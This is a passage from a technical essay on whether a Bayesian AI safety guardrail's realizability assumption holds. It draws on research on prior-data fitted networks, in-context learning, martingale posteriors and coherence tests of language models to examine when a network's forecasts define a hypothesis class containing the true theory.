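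## Realizability as a property of the tasks the network was trained on

LawZero's design defines the hypothesis class first and then trains a network to approximate beliefs about it. Many statisticians who use amortized inference start instead with the program that simulates the training problems. The natural way to read the realizability assumption is then to treat the distribution of problems the program generates as the prior, and the set of theories it can produce as the hypothesis class.

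This view is appealing because the generator is ordinary code that people can inspect, run and change. Training the network does not alter it. There is often a definite answer to whether a kind of theory is in the class. For example, a generator that only draws straight lines cannot produce a curve. Nobody needs the complete theory of the world that Requirement 3.11 demands, because each problem comes with its own small theory of one dataset. The weakness of this view is that reality may differ from the generator. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) note in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* that such networks lose accuracy and stability when the process behind the real data differs from the training conditions.

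### How a PFN learns the posterior forecast

Prior-data fitted networks, or PFNs, fit this view most closely. Their main use is to predict a missing column in a table. Given a few hundred patients with known diagnoses, for example, a PFN returns a probability for each possible diagnosis of a new patient. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, examine how well this works. Training repeats four steps:

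1. The generator draws a task, which is a rule that gives the probability of each label for any set of features. In the generator for TabICLv2, a recent PFN, the rule comes from a random causal graph with 2 to 32 nodes.
2. The generator uses the rule to produce a table of labelled rows, called the context, and one further row, called the query.
3. The network receives the context and the query's features, and returns a probability for each possible label of the query.
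4. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the query's actual label. An optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce this loss.

After training, the weights stay fixed, and a real table takes the place of the synthetic context.

The forecast that minimizes log loss is the one Bayes' rule gives, even though nobody applies the rule at any point. Suppose the generator draws one of the three coins from the first example, with prior weights of 0.45 for each biased coin and 0.10 for the fair one, and tosses it five times. Among the training sequences with three heads in the first four tosses, about 80 percent come from the coin biased towards heads, 9 percent from the coin biased towards tails and 11 percent from the fair coin. The fifth toss is therefore heads in about 68 percent of these sequences. A forecast of 0.68 minimizes log loss on them, and Bayes' rule gives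 the same forecast.

In general, let $\pi$ be the exact posterior forecast, $q$ the network's forecast and $R$ the average log loss over the generator's output. Then

$$R(q) - R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,D)\big)\Big] \ge 0$$

where the average runs over the contexts $D$ and queries $x$ that the generator produces. This difference is the amortization error. It is zero only if the network returns the exact posterior forecast on everything the generator produces, apart from cases with a total probability of zero. The formula puts no constraint on the network for data that the generator never produces, and almost none for data that it produces once in a billion draws.

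A PFN returns only a forecast averaged over theories, so its output does not contain the worst credible forecast that the harm bound needs.

### Where the error comes from on real data

Real tables come from a different distribution of tasks than synthetic ones. Hülskamp and colleagues divide the real tasks into a share $\lambda$ that the prior can express and a share $1-\lambda$ that lies where the prior has probability zero. The second share includes rules that the generator cannot produce, and also tables longer than any in training. They then compare the network with an oracle that knows the true rule behind each table. The network's extra log loss is

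$$\text{coverage} + \lambda\,(\text{amortization} + \text{context} + \text{transport}) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{off-support}$$

*Coverage* error measures misspecification as the KL divergence from a real task to the closest task in the prior, averaged over the real tasks. Suppose a fifth of the real coins land heads 60 percent of the time, while the generator still has only its three types. The fair coin is the closest type to these coins, with a divergence of 0.020, so the coverage error is 0.004. Better training cannot reduce the coverage error, because its definition does not involve the network.

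*Context* error is the loss that even an exact Bayesian would have, because a finite table leaves the task uncertain. *Amortization* error is the quantity defined above, measured on the generator's own tasks. It is the only term the training objective targets.

*Transport* error arises when real tasks have different frequencies from synthetic ones. Suppose 99 percent of the synthetic tasks are easy, with an extra loss of 0.01 each, and the rest are hard, with an extra loss of 0.5 each. The average extra loss on synthetic tasks is about 0.015. If half of the real tasks are hard, the average rises to 0.255, and the transport term accounts for the increase of 0.24. The class contains every task in this example, so the failure is closer to one of prior adequacy than of realizability, because the hard tasks had too little weight in training.

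The *off-support* term compares the network's loss on tasks outside the prior with the loss of the closest available theory, and it can be negative. If the network is given many tosses of a 60 percent coin and forecasts 0.6, its loss is 0.020 lower than the fair-coin theory's, which cancels the coverage error. The training objective does not ensure that this happens.

Hülskamp and colleagues say that measuring the coverage, transport and off-support terms for PFNs remains an open problem. So although the decomposition exactly defines the loss in performance that misspecification would cause, nobody yet knows how large that loss is for any PFN in use.

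$\lambda$ is also hard to apply to a guardrail. A company that fills in thousands of tables can ask what share of its task distribution the prior covers, but the harm bound concerns one world with one true theory. If the generator draws its parameters from a continuous distribution, any single theory has probability zero, so $\lambda$ is zero even when the coverage error is zero and the true theory lies in the middle of the class.

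For such priors, it is more useful to ask how much prior weight lies near the truth. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) takes this approach to in-context learning, in which a network, such as a PFN, learns from examples in its input without any change to its weights. It proves, under regularity conditions, that the posterior concentrates around the true task as examples accumulate, at a rate that depends on the training distribution. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) describes a related guarantee for real task distributions within a limited chi-squared divergence of the prior. In its usual form, that divergence is infinite if the real task distribution puts any weight where the prior has none, so this guarantee also assumes that the prior covers the real tasks.

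### How closely PFNs match the exact posterior

Measuring amortization error requires the exact posterior forecast, which nobody can compute for the generators now in use, even though people can read their code. These generators put only some nodes of the causal graph in the table and convert some of their values into categories. TabICLv2 also discards datasets that fail its tests of predictability, which changes the prior in a way the likelihood would have to account for.

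Hülskamp and colleagues therefore built a simpler prior. A small random network with two hidden layers turned four features into the probability of one of two labels. The features came either from a normal distribution or from the generator behind TabICL. The team trained PFNs with the TabICLv2 architecture on this prior and tested them on 512 tasks for each of two widths of the random network. As a reference, they ran 24 MCMC chains per task, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. The PFNs' average loss was very close to that of the MCMC reference for contexts from 4 to 4,096 rows.

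The remaining error was concentrated in a few inputs. For the largest PFN, the worst tenth of inputs accounted for 60 to 66 percent of the total error with 64 rows of context, and for more than 80 percent with 1,024 rows or more. With 4,096 rows, the PFN's forecast lay outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of inputs. The reference is also approximate, but the PFN's total error was several times larger than the reference's. An ordinary calibration check would have missed this, because on average the PFN was neither notably overconfident nor notably underconfident. With long contexts, however, it pulled confident forecasts towards one half. In a guardrail, that would overstate very small risks, which is the safer direction, but also understate risks close to certainty.

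In a further test, which is especially relevant to safety, the team multiplied the features by 1.5, 2 or 3 and generated labels with the same kind of random network as before. Only the inputs were unusual. The class and the prior over rules were unchanged, so the exact posterior was still the right target. With 64 or more rows of context, the gap between the PFN and the reference grew as the multiplier increased. A theory can therefore be in the class with its full prior weight while the network's forecasts drift away from the exact posterior, because training rarely covered similar inputs.

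### What disagreement between networks reveals

For the generators in actual use there is no reference to compare with, but one can train several networks on the same prior, with different random seeds and different synthetic data, and see how much they differ. Write $A$ for the amortization error and $\bar q$ for the average of the forecasts $q_1,\dots,q_K$. Hülskamp and colleagues show that

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A(q_k) = A(\bar q) + \text{the gain from averaging}$$

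The gain is the average log loss of the individual networks minus the log loss of their averaged forecast. Anyone can estimate it on fresh synthetic data without knowing the posterior. The team calls this part of the error removable because averaging removes it. The other part, $A(\bar q)$, is the error the networks share, and measuring it requires the posterior.

Suppose the exact posterior probability of harm is 0.2 and eight networks all return 0.01. Averaging their forecasts doesn't improve them, and each has a KL divergence of 0.43 from the exact one. Networks with the same architecture, optimizer and generator could easily make the same mistake, for instance because they all had too little training on the same rare cases. Misspecification is even harder to detect by comparing networks, because better training brings them closer to agreement on the same wrong forecast.

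The team measured how disagreement changes with scale, using 30 real classification datasets from the TabArena benchmark. The error due to limited data fell roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of training data, as theory predicts, but disagreement flattened after about 10,000 synthetic datasets. Beyond that point, the share of cases on which two small TabICLv2 networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1 to 7.6 percent. For nanoTabPFN, another small PFN, it fell from 6.7 to 3.7 percent. Increasing the size of the TabICLv2 networks from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters lowered disagreement from 7.5 to 5.9 percent.

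Ensembles of eight networks, or four at the largest of these sizes, outperformed their average member on the same 30 datasets. With 1,000 rows of context, they improved the average log probability of the correct label by 1.7 to 3.1 percent. The team then trained eight networks of 27.5 million parameters, the full size of TabICLv2. Their ensemble beat the average member on all 38 TabArena classification datasets. On 170 datasets from another benchmark, the ensemble's advantage stayed at about 0.8 percent after each of three stages of training, although every network improved from stage to stage.

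This bears on Bengio's argument that more computing power brings a network closer to the exact posterior. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) supports him in theory, with a bound that splits the gap between network and posterior into a part from limited training and a part from the network's limited expressiveness. In the PFN experiments, the part from limited training shrank as expected. Hülskamp and colleagues suspect that much of the lasting disagreement comes from the optimizer, which reaches different solutions in different runs. The networks were tiny by current standards and covered a narrow range of sizes, so the result does not refute Bengio's argument, but it does show that more computing power does not automatically close the gap. The lasting disagreement seems to lie in cases that are rare under the prior, which is where many hazards would be.

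The full-size networks also disagreed more on datasets that the team classed as beyond the prior. The median divergence between their predictions was 0.0043 on these 38 datasets, compared with 0.0011 on the 30 datasets within the prior. Even on the datasets beyond the prior, two networks chose different labels in only about 2 percent of cases at the median. But the team counted a dataset as within the prior if it had at most 100 features, 10 classes and 48,000 training rows, and was split randomly into training and test rows. A dataset can meet all those conditions and still follow a rule that the generator cannot produce.

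### Networks that succeed outside their training prior

A negative off-support term would mean that a network can do well on tasks its prior excludes. Experiments with linear regression show that this happens. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks defined by eight hidden coefficients. The network saw up to 16 noisy examples and had to predict each next value. Before training, the researchers drew a fixed list of coefficient vectors from a normal distribution, and all the training tasks came from that list.

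They compared the network with two exact Bayesian forecasters. One used the list as its prior, so it gave no weight to any other vector. The other used the whole normal distribution, which amounts to ridge regression, a method that shrinks estimated coefficients towards zero. With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the network behaved like the first forecaster and did badly on new vectors. With about 32,000 tasks, it behaved like ridge regression and did well on new vectors too.

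The change occurred at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more examples of each task moved the network towards the list forecaster, as expected. Above it, more examples moved the network towards ridge regression, even though the list forecaster would have had a lower training loss. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar transition with more structured training tasks.

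The new vectors in this experiment came from the same normal distribution as the list. One could therefore say that the prior was always the program that drew the list, and that a long enough list let the network recover that program. The distinction between the list and the program hardly matters for a PFN, because a PFN gets a fresh task at every step.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested networks on tasks that the training distribution could not produce. They treated each task as a point on a ten-dimensional sphere and trained networks only on points within a certain angle of one pole. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well only inside the training region. Above it, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy labels, the transition moved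 to about 135 degrees. An exact Bayesian with the training prior gives zero weight to every task outside the region, so the networks that succeeded there departed from the optimal forecaster for their training objective. Within their own region, networks trained on small regions beat ordinary least squares when they had few examples, because the narrow prior made up for the missing data.

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon (2026) proves for a simplified model that diverse training lets a transformer handle new tasks within the span of the training tasks, even in regions that contained no training tasks, but not outside the span. The span is the set of all vectors one can build by adding and scaling the training vectors. Even a small region of the sphere spans the whole space, so all the tasks that Goddard and colleagues tested were within the span. The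 span therefore cannot fully explain which new tasks a network can handle, because networks trained on small regions failed outside them. But Kwon's result fits earlier findings that Goddard and colleagues cite, in which transformers failed on tasks orthogonal to their training tasks and mostly failed when the relationship between inputs and labels changed.

New types of function are harder still. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested transformers on mathematical functions unlike those in training. The networks behaved as if they were choosing a function from the training class and adjusting it to fit the examples, which is close to what an exact Bayesian with a misspecified class would do. This result is more worrying for a guardrail, because an unfamiliar hazard may well involve a new mechanism rather than new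 coefficients in a familiar one.

### Which prior the network uses

A defender of realizability can argue that these networks are still Bayesian, but with a wider prior than the one their designers wrote down. This describes well what happened above the threshold in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) generalizes this idea by modelling a network's behaviour as a weighted mixture of two Bayesian forecasters, one with a prior over the tasks seen in training and one with a prior over the distribution they came from. The weights depend on how well each forecaster fits the training data and how complex it is. The second forecaster can receive more weight because its general rule is much simpler than a list of thirty thousand vectors.

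The network may lose this wider prior with further training. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studies artificial documents whose words are drawn at random from one of $D$ topics, where each topic assigns a probability to each of $K$ words. One way to predict the next word is to count how often each word has appeared so far, add one to each count, and rescale the counts into probabilities. This works for any topic, including topics absent from training. The other way is to learn the $D$ training topics and infer which of them produced the document.

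According to their theory, the number of documents needed to learn the general rule does not depend on $D$, but learning the topics requires more training words than there are parameters, roughly $DK$. With 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 words, that threshold is about 128 documents. One-layer transformers followed both predictions. As the training set grew, their loss on new topics first fell, then rose as they specialised in the training topics. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a growing corpus must eventually end the general phase, unless limits on the network's size or training prevent this.

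The regression networks above the threshold did not specialise, even though they saw nearly 4,000 sequences for each of 32,768 tasks, so a shortage of data seems unlikely to be the reason. Raventós and colleagues suspect some form of implicit regularization, meaning that the optimizer tends toward simpler solutions even though the training objective doesn't explicitly reward simplicity. The two results come from different kinds of task, and it is unclear which better predicts what a large world model would do.

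In both cases, though, the network succeeds outside the prior because training did not fully minimize the loss. A designer therefore cannot count on the network to both match the posterior, as Bengio hopes it will with more computing power, and make up for a missing theory.

So these experiments do not justify the assumption in the form that a guarantee needs. A bound proved for the training prior does not apply to a network whose forecasts no longer match that prior, and proving one for the wider prior would require knowing what that prior is. Raventós and colleagues could identify it because they had built the problem and could compute ridge regression. Goddard and colleagues leave open what prior would produce their networks' forecasts. One could try to infer a prior from the forecasts, but then the training tasks would no longer define the class.

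### A world model trained on human text

Nobody specified the process that generates human text, but the log-loss argument still holds because it applies to any process that produces data. A language model that minimizes its loss approximates the true distribution of the next word given the preceding text. Cagnetta and Christensen regard mixtures like their topic model as natural models of large, varied corpora. One might conclude that the situations people write about are the tasks, and that their frequencies in the corpus are the prior.

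But text does not come divided into tasks, and the data may not determine the division. If every document in the topic model had only one word, the corpus would determine only the average of the topics, and infinitely many sets of topics would fit it. When there are no more topics than words in the vocabulary, three words per document are generally enough to identify the topics, but this result assumes that each document has a single topic and its words are independent. Real text satisfies neither condition. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to sort a language corpus into tasks or measure their diversity. Without such a division, $\lambda$ and the coverage error have no definite values.

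A corpus is also more like the fixed list of regression tasks than like a program, because nobody can run it again to get new tasks. The regression experiments suggest that a network might learn either the list or something broader, depending on a threshold. Nobody knows where that threshold would be for text.

A more basic problem is that a corpus is produced by people writing. An accurate theory of that process gives the right probabilities for what people will report about a valve, and it would be just as accurate even if the valve could fail in a way that nobody has ever described. Realizability for the text therefore does not imply realizability for the harm. LawZero's design addresses this by treating claims as evidence about latent facts, but its prior over those facts comes from a mathematical definition, not from the training tasks.

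The view fits one part of that programme well. When the inference machine in the 2025 Scientist AI design trains on the world model's synthetic data, the world model does the job of a PFN's task generator. The inference machine's hypothesis class is then the set of theories the world model generates, its prior is how often each one appears, and the error decomposition applies directly. If the world model never generates the true theory, training the inference machine for longer will not add that theory to the hypothesis class.

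## Realizability as a property of the network's own forecasts

Some networks in the regression experiments did well on tasks that their training prior excluded, so that prior cannot describe how they forecast. One response is to infer the prior from the forecasts instead of from the training. On this view, if a network forecasts exactly as a Bayesian with some prior would, that prior is the network's prior, and the theories it covers are the hypothesis class. This requires no access to the weights or the training data, and it applies even to a language model whose corpus nobody can divide into tasks. It assumes that some prior fits the forecasts, and the evidence for that in language models is mixed.

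### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a forecaster has seen $n$ tosses of a coin, $k$ of them heads, and gives the next toss a probability of heads of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The rule does not refer to any theories or prior. It gives the sequence heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. For tails, heads, heads, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Observations under this rule are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them never changes the probability of the sequence.

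The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeable forecasts always imply a prior. If a forecaster's probabilities for an endless sequence of tosses are exchangeable, they match those of a Bayesian who thinks that the coin has a fixed but unknown probability of heads $\theta$, its bias. The forecasts also determine the prior $\pi$ over biases uniquely:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\pi(\theta)$$

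The rule above gives any sequence with $k$ heads a probability of $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, which is the value of this integral when $\pi$ is uniform. So a forecaster who follows the rule has a uniform prior over coin biases, even if no one specified it.

Realizability then has a definite meaning that people can test without looking inside the network. If the forecaster sees a long sequence in which 60 percent of the tosses are heads, its forecasts under the rule settle at 0.6. If the implied prior covered only the three coins of the first example, they would settle at 0.5, because the fair coin is the closest of the three, and this would reveal that the prior lacks the right coin. Even under the rule, the harm bound would not apply, because it does not cover continuous priors such as the uniform one.

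### Martingale posteriors

One forecast does not show how uncertain the forecaster is about the coin. After two heads in four tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does a forecaster who is certain that the coin is fair. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, point out that forecasts of a single step cannot identify the distribution over biases, but that simulated sequences can. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, had turned this idea into a general method, which they call predictive resampling:

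1. Start from the real data and compute the forecast for the next observation.
2. Draw an observation from that forecast and add it to the data.
3. Continue until the quantity of interest, here the share of heads, settles at some value.
4. Go back to the real data and repeat the whole procedure many times.

When the forecaster is certain that the coin is fair, every run settles at 0.5. With the rule, the runs settle at different values, 90 percent of them between 0.19 and 0.81. Joseph Doob showed in 1949 that for a Bayesian forecaster, the distribution of these final values is exactly the posterior. Fong and colleagues illustrated this by taking ten observations from a normal distribution and extending each run by a thousand simulated observations. The distribution of the resulting means closely matched the posterior they had calculated directly.

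They then drop the requirement that the forecasts come from a prior. In its place they use the *martingale property*: averaged over the observations that the forecaster itself would simulate, every later forecast equals the current one. Writing $p_n(z)$ for the forecast probability of outcome $z$ after $n$ observations,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_{n+k}(z)\,\big|\,z_1,\dots,z_n\big] = p_n(z)$$

The rule has this property. After two heads in four tosses, the next forecast will be 4/7 if the fifth toss is heads and 3/7 if it is tails, and these average to the current forecast of 1/2. The property guarantees that the forecasts converge in each run, and the distribution of their limits across runs is the *martingale posterior*. Exchangeable forecasts always have the property, but some forecasts have it without being exchangeable, so the method covers more than ordinary Bayesian inference.

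Statisticians call the result prior-free, which means only that nobody specifies an explicit prior on the parameter, according to *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026). The forecasts can still rule out the truth. For example, if a forecaster is certain that every coin is fair, the forecasts have the martingale property even when the real coin is biased, because the average is taken over tosses the forecaster simulates. The supermartingale used to derive the harm bound is defined over data from the true theory, so that argument needs realizability. Fong and colleagues focus on independent observations and leave misspecification as an open question.

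### Recovering the beliefs of a PFN

PFNs are a natural choice for this because they are trained to produce the Bayesian forecast. *TabMGP* (2025) runs predictive resampling on the forecasts of TabPFN, a widely used PFN for tables. If those forecasts were exactly Bayesian, resampling them would recover the exact posterior, but *PFN-TS* (2026) reports that neither TabPFN nor TabICL has the exact martingale property.

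Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, work around the problem by taking only the starting forecast from the PFN and computing all later forecasts with a fixed formula that has the martingale property by construction. This is also much faster than calling the network again for every simulated observation. But as they acknowledge, the implied prior then depends on the formula as well as the network.

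On eight real datasets, intervals computed with TabPFN for the 90th percentile of the outcome contained the reference value for 79 to 99 percent of test points, depending on the dataset. The target was 90 percent. The bootstrap, a standard method that refits the model to resampled data, achieved 57 to 90 percent. Since the true percentile is unknown in real data, the reference value came from another PFN given four times as much data. The test therefore could not detect an error that both PFNs shared, such as one caused by a kind of theory missing from their common training prior.

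A different route uses the network's own updates on the real data. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, start from the observation that forecasts which still move a lot imply a lot of uncertainty. Let $\Delta_k$ be the change in the forecast when the $k$-th observation arrives. In the simplest case, their estimate of the posterior variance after $n$ observations is

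$$\frac{V_n}{n}, \qquad V_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2 \Delta_k^2$$

When the rule is applied to a fair coin, the $k$-th toss moves the forecast by about $1/(2k)$, so the formula correctly gives a variance of about $1/(4n)$. If the forecaster is certain that the coin is fair, the forecast never moves and the variance is zero.

Fortini and colleagues trained a small network on coin sequences with a uniform prior, and the posterior they recovered closely matched the exact one after 200 tosses. Their method needs weaker conditions than the martingale property, and this network's forecasts were consistent with those conditions. For TabPFN, noise in the simulations prevented them from checking the conditions, though its intervals on synthetic data with 1,000 rows still reached or exceeded the intended coverage. They therefore have good results for a PFN in practical use, but no evidence that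 the theory applies to it.

### Tests on language models

Falck and colleagues tested the martingale property in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a series of observations, had it continue the series many times, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model. The data were coin tosses, draws from a normal distribution, or short text records of whether patients had a symptom and a disease.

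After 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. When they generated 100 more, the models often failed. On normally distributed data, every model tested except GPT-3.5 failed clearly in the main setting, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient records. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They imagine a company that, halfway through a drug trial, has a language model simulate the remaining patients to help decide whether to stop early. Without the martingale property, the expected result can change as the model generates more patients, even though they add no new information.

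Earlier tests used older models and had them continue lists of coin tosses, which few people use language models to do. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on multiple-choice questions. They instructed a model to answer the same question many times in a row and recorded its exact probabilities for each option at every step. In the case they show in detail, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. The drift was smaller when they started from a few answers the model had given independently, and also when they fine-tuned the model to make its early forecasts match its later ones.

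Kim and colleagues interpret the stable state as the model's true belief, but their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On the CommonsenseQA benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's stabilized answers were right 50 percent of the time, while its direct answers were right 78 percent of the time. When the procedure started from five independent answers, accuracy returned to 78 percent. If the two procedures give such different answers, it is unclear which shows what the model believes. Stability is also easy to achieve by copying. A model that mostly repeats its earlier answers in proportion to how often they occurred can have the martingale property without knowing anything about the question. Kim and colleagues stress that the property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

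Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesians and ask how much the departures increase log loss. They show how to measure the increase when the order of the examples affects a model's forecasts but shouldn't. After 256 coin tosses, the log loss of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits per toss higher than that of the exact Bayesian forecast, and the log loss of Qwen2.5-14B was 0.011 bits higher. On a harder regression task with two input variables, the excess for the 7B model was still 0.318 bits after 100 examples.

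An excess of 0.02 bits is very little for ordinary forecasting, but it can matter for a guardrail, because even large errors about rare events add little to log loss. Suppose the exact posterior probability of harm is one in a thousand and the network returns one in ten thousand. This tenfold understatement adds only 0.002 bits to the expected log loss, a tenth of Qwen2.5-7B's excess on coin tosses.

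Networks can also learn to ignore order when it is irrelevant. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In one experiment, the order of earlier trials carried no information, and shuffling them barely changed the models' forecasts. In another, each trial depended on the previous answer, and shuffling did change the forecasts.

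All these tests concern how forecasts change as data arrive. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test whether forecasts made at a single moment are consistent with one another. They asked fifteen models, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of related events, such as a stock's return falling within various ranges. In one case, a model gave two adjacent ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Anyone who could bet at these odds could guarantee a profit, an arrangement called a Dutch book.

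The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked measures the incoherence. It also equals the correction needed, since at least one forecast must change by that much to make the forecasts coherent. Over 100 cases, it averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Incoherence rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. More coherent models were generally more accurate, but coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain of a single absurd outcome is perfectly coherent.

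### What a failed test means for realizability

A network that forecasts one observation at a time always assigns a probability to every sequence, which is the product of its forecasts. A failed martingale test shows that no prior over fixed theories with independent observations, such as coin biases, produces these probabilities, even though the network still assigns them. For example, if a network's forecasts drift towards heads the longer it simulates, no prior over biases produces them. It then makes no sense to ask how much prior weight the network gives to the fair coin, and realizability for that class is neither true nor false.

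Drift can be reasonable if the world may change, for example if the coin wears down on one side. The forecasts might then match a prior over theories of wearing coins. We can always get a prior by treating the network's entire probability distribution over sequences as a single theory with a prior weight of one, but realizability then requires the network to be exactly right about everything, which no trained network is. If a model gives incoherent answers in separate sessions, as in the experiments of Andrews and Sarkar, even this fails, because no single probability distribution fits all its answers.

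No physical device follows Bayes' rule exactly, and approximately Bayesian beliefs seem good enough for an average forecast. But the guarantee behind the harm bound is about the posterior probability of a particular theory, which may be tiny, and forecasts that are only roughly Bayesian can be consistent with priors that give that theory very different weights.

### One forecast, many sets of theories

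Even if a network's forecasts were perfectly coherent, they might not identify a unique set of theories. De Finetti's theorem gives a unique prior because it assumes exchangeable observations, which restricts the theories to coins with fixed biases. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that a similar result holds for sequences with limited memory, which are mixtures of Markov chains. In each chain, the next outcome depends only on a fixed number of recent ones. Without such structure, a theory can be any rule that maps histories to forecasts, and many different sets of theories are compatible with the same forecasts.

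Suppose a network gives an action a 0.5 probability of causing harm. That forecast might average two equally weighted theories, one predicting harm with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, or it might come from a single theory that predicts harm with probability 0.5. A guardrail that uses the worst credible theory returns 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, although the forecast is the same. Other ways of dividing the forecast among theories give other values. The table assumes that a theory needs at least about a millionth of the posterior probability to count as credible.

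| How the forecast of 0.5 divides into theories | Harm under the worst credible theory |
|---|---|
| One theory: harm has probability 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two theories of equal weight: 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two theories of equal weight: harm is certain, harm is impossible | 1 |
| Half the weight on a theory in which harm is impossible, the rest spread equally over a billion theories in which it is certain | 0 |

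In the last row, each theory that predicts harm has too little weight to be credible, so the guardrail ignores all of them. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only theories with enough prior weight. But a reader cannot tell from the forecast alone which row applies, so the bound could be anything from zero to one.

If the same kind of event happens repeatedly, the forecasts can distinguish some of these cases. With the theories at 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of two harmful events in a row is 0.41, and the forecast rises to 0.82 after the first. With the single theory, the probability of two in a row is 0.25, and the forecast stays at 0.5. This is why predictive resampling works for coins, but it cannot help when nobody will repeat the action or when the harm leaves nobody to observe a second case.

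TabPFN is a practical example. Far from any data, its forecasts give all classes about the same probability. In two of their synthetic tests, Fortini and colleagues found that their method attributes this mostly to chance, with little uncertainty about which theory is true. Most people would instead attribute it to the network's lack of knowledge about such regions. If one of the classes were harm, the method would be close to the first row of the table in the unfamiliar situations where a guardrail should account for worse possibilities.

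A system that only makes forecasts can therefore supply the posterior average, which is all the guardrail in Bengio's 2026 design needs. For repeated, exchangeable events, it can also supply a cautious estimate. After two heads in four tosses, under the rule, 95 percent of the posterior lies below a bias of 0.81, so a guardrail could use 0.81 instead of 0.5. If the coins really came from a uniform prior, 95 percent of coins with this record would, on average, have a bias of at most 0.81. The forecasts cannot supply the credible set for a one-off event or the prior weight of the true theory.

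### Adding latent explanations

Bengio and his colleagues have a reply, because their Predictor also gives probabilities for statements about hidden causes. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 that a valve is stuck, and puts the probability of harm at 0.9 if the valve is stuck and 0.1 if it is not. The overall probability of harm is then 0.5, but the Predictor also gives the 0.9 probability for the worse case. This answers the objection as long as the system reports more than the overall probability.

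The result still depends on which hidden causes the Explainer proposes. Suppose that a seal is also cracked with probability 0.5, independently of the valve, and that the Predictor's probabilities of harm are as follows:

| | Seal cracked | Seal intact |
|---|---|---|
| **Valve stuck** | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **Valve free** | 0.2 | 0.0 |

An explanation that mentions only the valve gives a worst case of 0.9, one that mentions only the seal gives 0.6, and one that mentions both gives 1.0. In all three cases, the probabilities are coherent and the overall forecast is 0.5. Adding detail keeps raising the worst case until each possibility either includes or excludes the harm. Something other than the forecasts has to determine how detailed a theory should be. In Bengio's mathematics, the prior over causal models does this, so the reply brings back the assumptions about language and description length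 that the appeal to forecasts was supposed to avoid.

The extra probabilities also need to be right. If someone can inspect the valve, the network's probabilities for it are ordinary forecasts that people can check. If nobody can, two networks may give the same probabilities for everything observable but different ones for the valve, and no data will show which is correct. Andrews and Sarkar saw incoherence increase as they asked about more closely related events, and an explanation consists of closely related events, so a language model's probabilities for the valve and the seal might not even average back to the forecast they are meant to explain.

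## Guarantees that do not require the true theory to be in the class

Whether the hypothesis class comes from a language, from training tasks or from a network's own forecasts, we still have to assume that it contains the true theory. That is a lot to assume in any large problem, so some researchers have looked for guarantees that don't require it. A learner could aim only to find the closest theory in the class. Its designers could measure safety against its own posterior instead of against the world. Or they could allow theories that describe only part of the world. Each approach replaces realizability with another assumption.

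### Convergence to the closest theory

Suppose again that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and the class contains only the three coins from the first example. The fair coin is the closest to the truth, and the log odds between it and the coin biased towards heads shift towards the fair coin by an average of 0.034 nats per toss. After a thousand tosses, the average shift is 34 nats, which easily overcomes prior odds of 4.5 to 1 against the fair coin, so the posterior converges on it.

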